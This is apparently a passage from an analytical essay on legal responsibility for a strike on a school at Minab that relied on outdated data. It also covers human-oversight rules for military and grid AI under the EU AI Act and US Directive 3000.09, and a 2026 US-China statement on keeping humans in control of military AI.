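The analyses disagree most about criminal responsibility. According to Just Security, a war crime requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard even if it was grossly negligent. In the Asser Institute analysis, Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In this case, Bo thinks it would be hard to deny that those responsible either intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

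Part of this disagreement is about the law. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. On the facts known in March, Bo's inference about intent seems too strong. The officers' failure to check an old label suggests that they didn't know about the school at least as strongly as it suggests that they meant to hit it.

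Recklessness became more plausible in July, when CNN's sources described the platform's built-in alerts about outdated intelligence. Someone who dismissed such an alert knew of a risk. How serious a risk they knew of depends on unpublished details, such as whether the alert mentioned a school and whether the platform showed similar alerts for hundreds of other targets. If alerts were that common, officers may have learned to ignore them.

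Just Security also doubts that commanders could be liable for their subordinates' actions, on the grounds that they would have to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, whereas military commanders can be liable if they should have known. The conclusion may still be right, because commanders can be liable in this way only if a subordinate committed a crime, and perhaps nobody did.

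Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and was at least negligent in failing to perform it. They would not need to prove intent to hit a school. But the charge applies only to uniformed service members, not civilian analysts, and prosecutors would have to connect the failure to a particular person.

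Holding an individual responsible for the strike could be difficult. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated data would not have exposed the mistake. Each reviewer may have reasonably relied on the one before. If an analyst's earlier discovery of the school never reached the people who developed targets, as the Associated Press reported, the organisation had the necessary knowledge even if no individual who approved the strike did.

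In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. A report for the Yugoslavia tribunal advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The same reasoning could protect the officers who received the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on Minab, unless they also received warnings about the data. It would not protect the United States, because a state can be responsible for breaching the laws of war even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

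The sources also differ on the role of AI. The Asser Institute analysis considers AI unlikely to have been the main cause, but says that if planners used an AI platform and failed to set it up to flag old data, that failure would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog is more wary of separating "human error" from the software, because AI may have influenced earlier steps even if a person made the final mistake. Both positions are conditional because the military has not disclosed what the software did.

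Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that after the first one the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. There may have been a second failure to verify if anyone could have seen the result of the first strike and stopped the others, but if all three missiles were already in the air, operators probably had no further decision to make. The Pentagon's unpublished report may record whether the later missiles could have been stopped.

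### European and American rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules about human oversight, but they don't apply to the air-defence officer because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 mainly concerns the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention time. A grid controller who receives 40 verdicts an hour, each needing five minutes' work, has 200 minutes of work to do every hour and would have to argue that "support" includes enough colleagues to share it.

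The controller's detector may not count as high-risk. The category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a program that only looks for falsified readings, even though the program's mistakes could black out a city. Aircraft equipment mostly comes under separate aviation rules.

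The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as power grids and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A grid company should confirm which date applies to it, but it has good reasons to provide proper oversight before then.

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US military policy on autonomous weapons, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, which would provide the evidence an authenticity detector needs. But it doesn't set a minimum amount of time or evidence for the human judgment. Some supervised weapons that defend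 bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from its senior-level review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They think policymakers have neglected this software on the assumption that a person who makes the final decision is still exercising judgement. The directive might therefore cover an authenticity detector built into a missile system but not the same detector in a separate intelligence program, even if officers relied on both when deciding to fire.

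Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive and naming one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would help with the problem at Minab, where responsibility may be spread over so many people that nobody can be charged. It could also make a scapegoat of an officer who has no time to check. They reduce this danger by also asking for careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, training, and records of the AI's reasoning. An organisation that adopted only the first proposal would know whom to punish, but mistakes would be just as likely. The named person should at least have the power to slow the work down.

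### The US and Chinese statements of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

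The official Chinese account is less specific and doesn't mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

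A shared commitment to human involvement could still be valuable, particularly for nuclear weapons, because it rules out a fully automatic launch. But neither statement defines what the person must be able to check, whether they need evidence from outside the AI, or whether they must be free to refuse. An officer who approves 20 tracks in a minute would count as involved in every decision, despite having an average of three seconds to check each track.

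"Major" is undefined too. Shooting down one aircraft might not count as a major military action, even if the aircraft is an airliner and the attack starts a war. If software accepts false data as authentic and a person then orders the attack, the AI has arguably made no military decision, so both governments could say they had kept their word.
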